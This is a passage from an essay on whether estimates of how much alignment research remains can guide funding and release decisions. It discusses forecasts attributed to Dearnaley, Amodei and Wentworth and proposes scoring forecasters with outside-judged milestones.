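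No one could check the estimate, because there is no list of the remaining work. A person who thinks alignment is 40% done and one who thinks it is 2% done could agree about every experiment so far. Dearnaley called the figure a gut feeling and said it was most likely to be wrong if alignment depends on an idea nobody has had yet. In that case, much of the past effort may contribute nothing, and more of the same effort won't bring the end closer. Researchers can measure the field's growth and, under a fixed counting rule, the number of person-years, but neither is progress unless effort reliably produces solutions.

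### Are rough dates good enough for funding?

A defender of such estimates can reply that people have to allocate money and staff now and can use a rough date without a definition of success. Dearnaley, for instance, concluded that the field should grow much faster. His conclusion would be the same whether the work is 10% or 20% done, since neither figure leads to completion within five years at the current rate. Amodei likewise compared five to ten years for interpretability with the possibility of extremely capable AI in 2026 or 2027. The gap was large enough to justify more investment, even if each date was wrong by a year or two.

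Many choices depend only on coarse dates. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* discusses two rules of thumb from the researcher John Wentworth. If the rapid rise of AGI is more than about 18 months away, researchers should plan long-term projects. If AGI is more than about five years away, the field should invest heavily in recruiting and mentoring. The post accepts most of this but disagrees with Wentworth's conclusion that such dates matter little to alignment research.

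If the linked AGI forecast had a median of four years and were uncertain by a factor of two, there would be a 92% chance that AGI was more than 18 months away and a 38% chance that it was more than five years away. That is precise enough for choosing research projects but too vague for deciding on investment in training.

The reply works when every plausible definition of success leads to the same decision, as is often true of giving more money to a neglected field. It works less well when funders have to choose between lines of research, because the line with the fastest-rising score may only have the easiest metric. It doesn't work for deciding whether to release a powerful model, because a developer who relies on a forecast that alignment will be solved in 2030 still has to find out in 2030 whether it has been.

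Funders also need to learn whose forecasts to trust, which requires forecasts that can be scored. They could ask applicants for a numerical probability of reaching a milestone on a named test by a given date, and have an outside judge decide whether it was reached. When a project changes its metric, funders could also pay to run the old and new tests on the same systems. After a few years, these grants would show which trends hold when the test changes, though they still wouldn't show when alignment will be solved.
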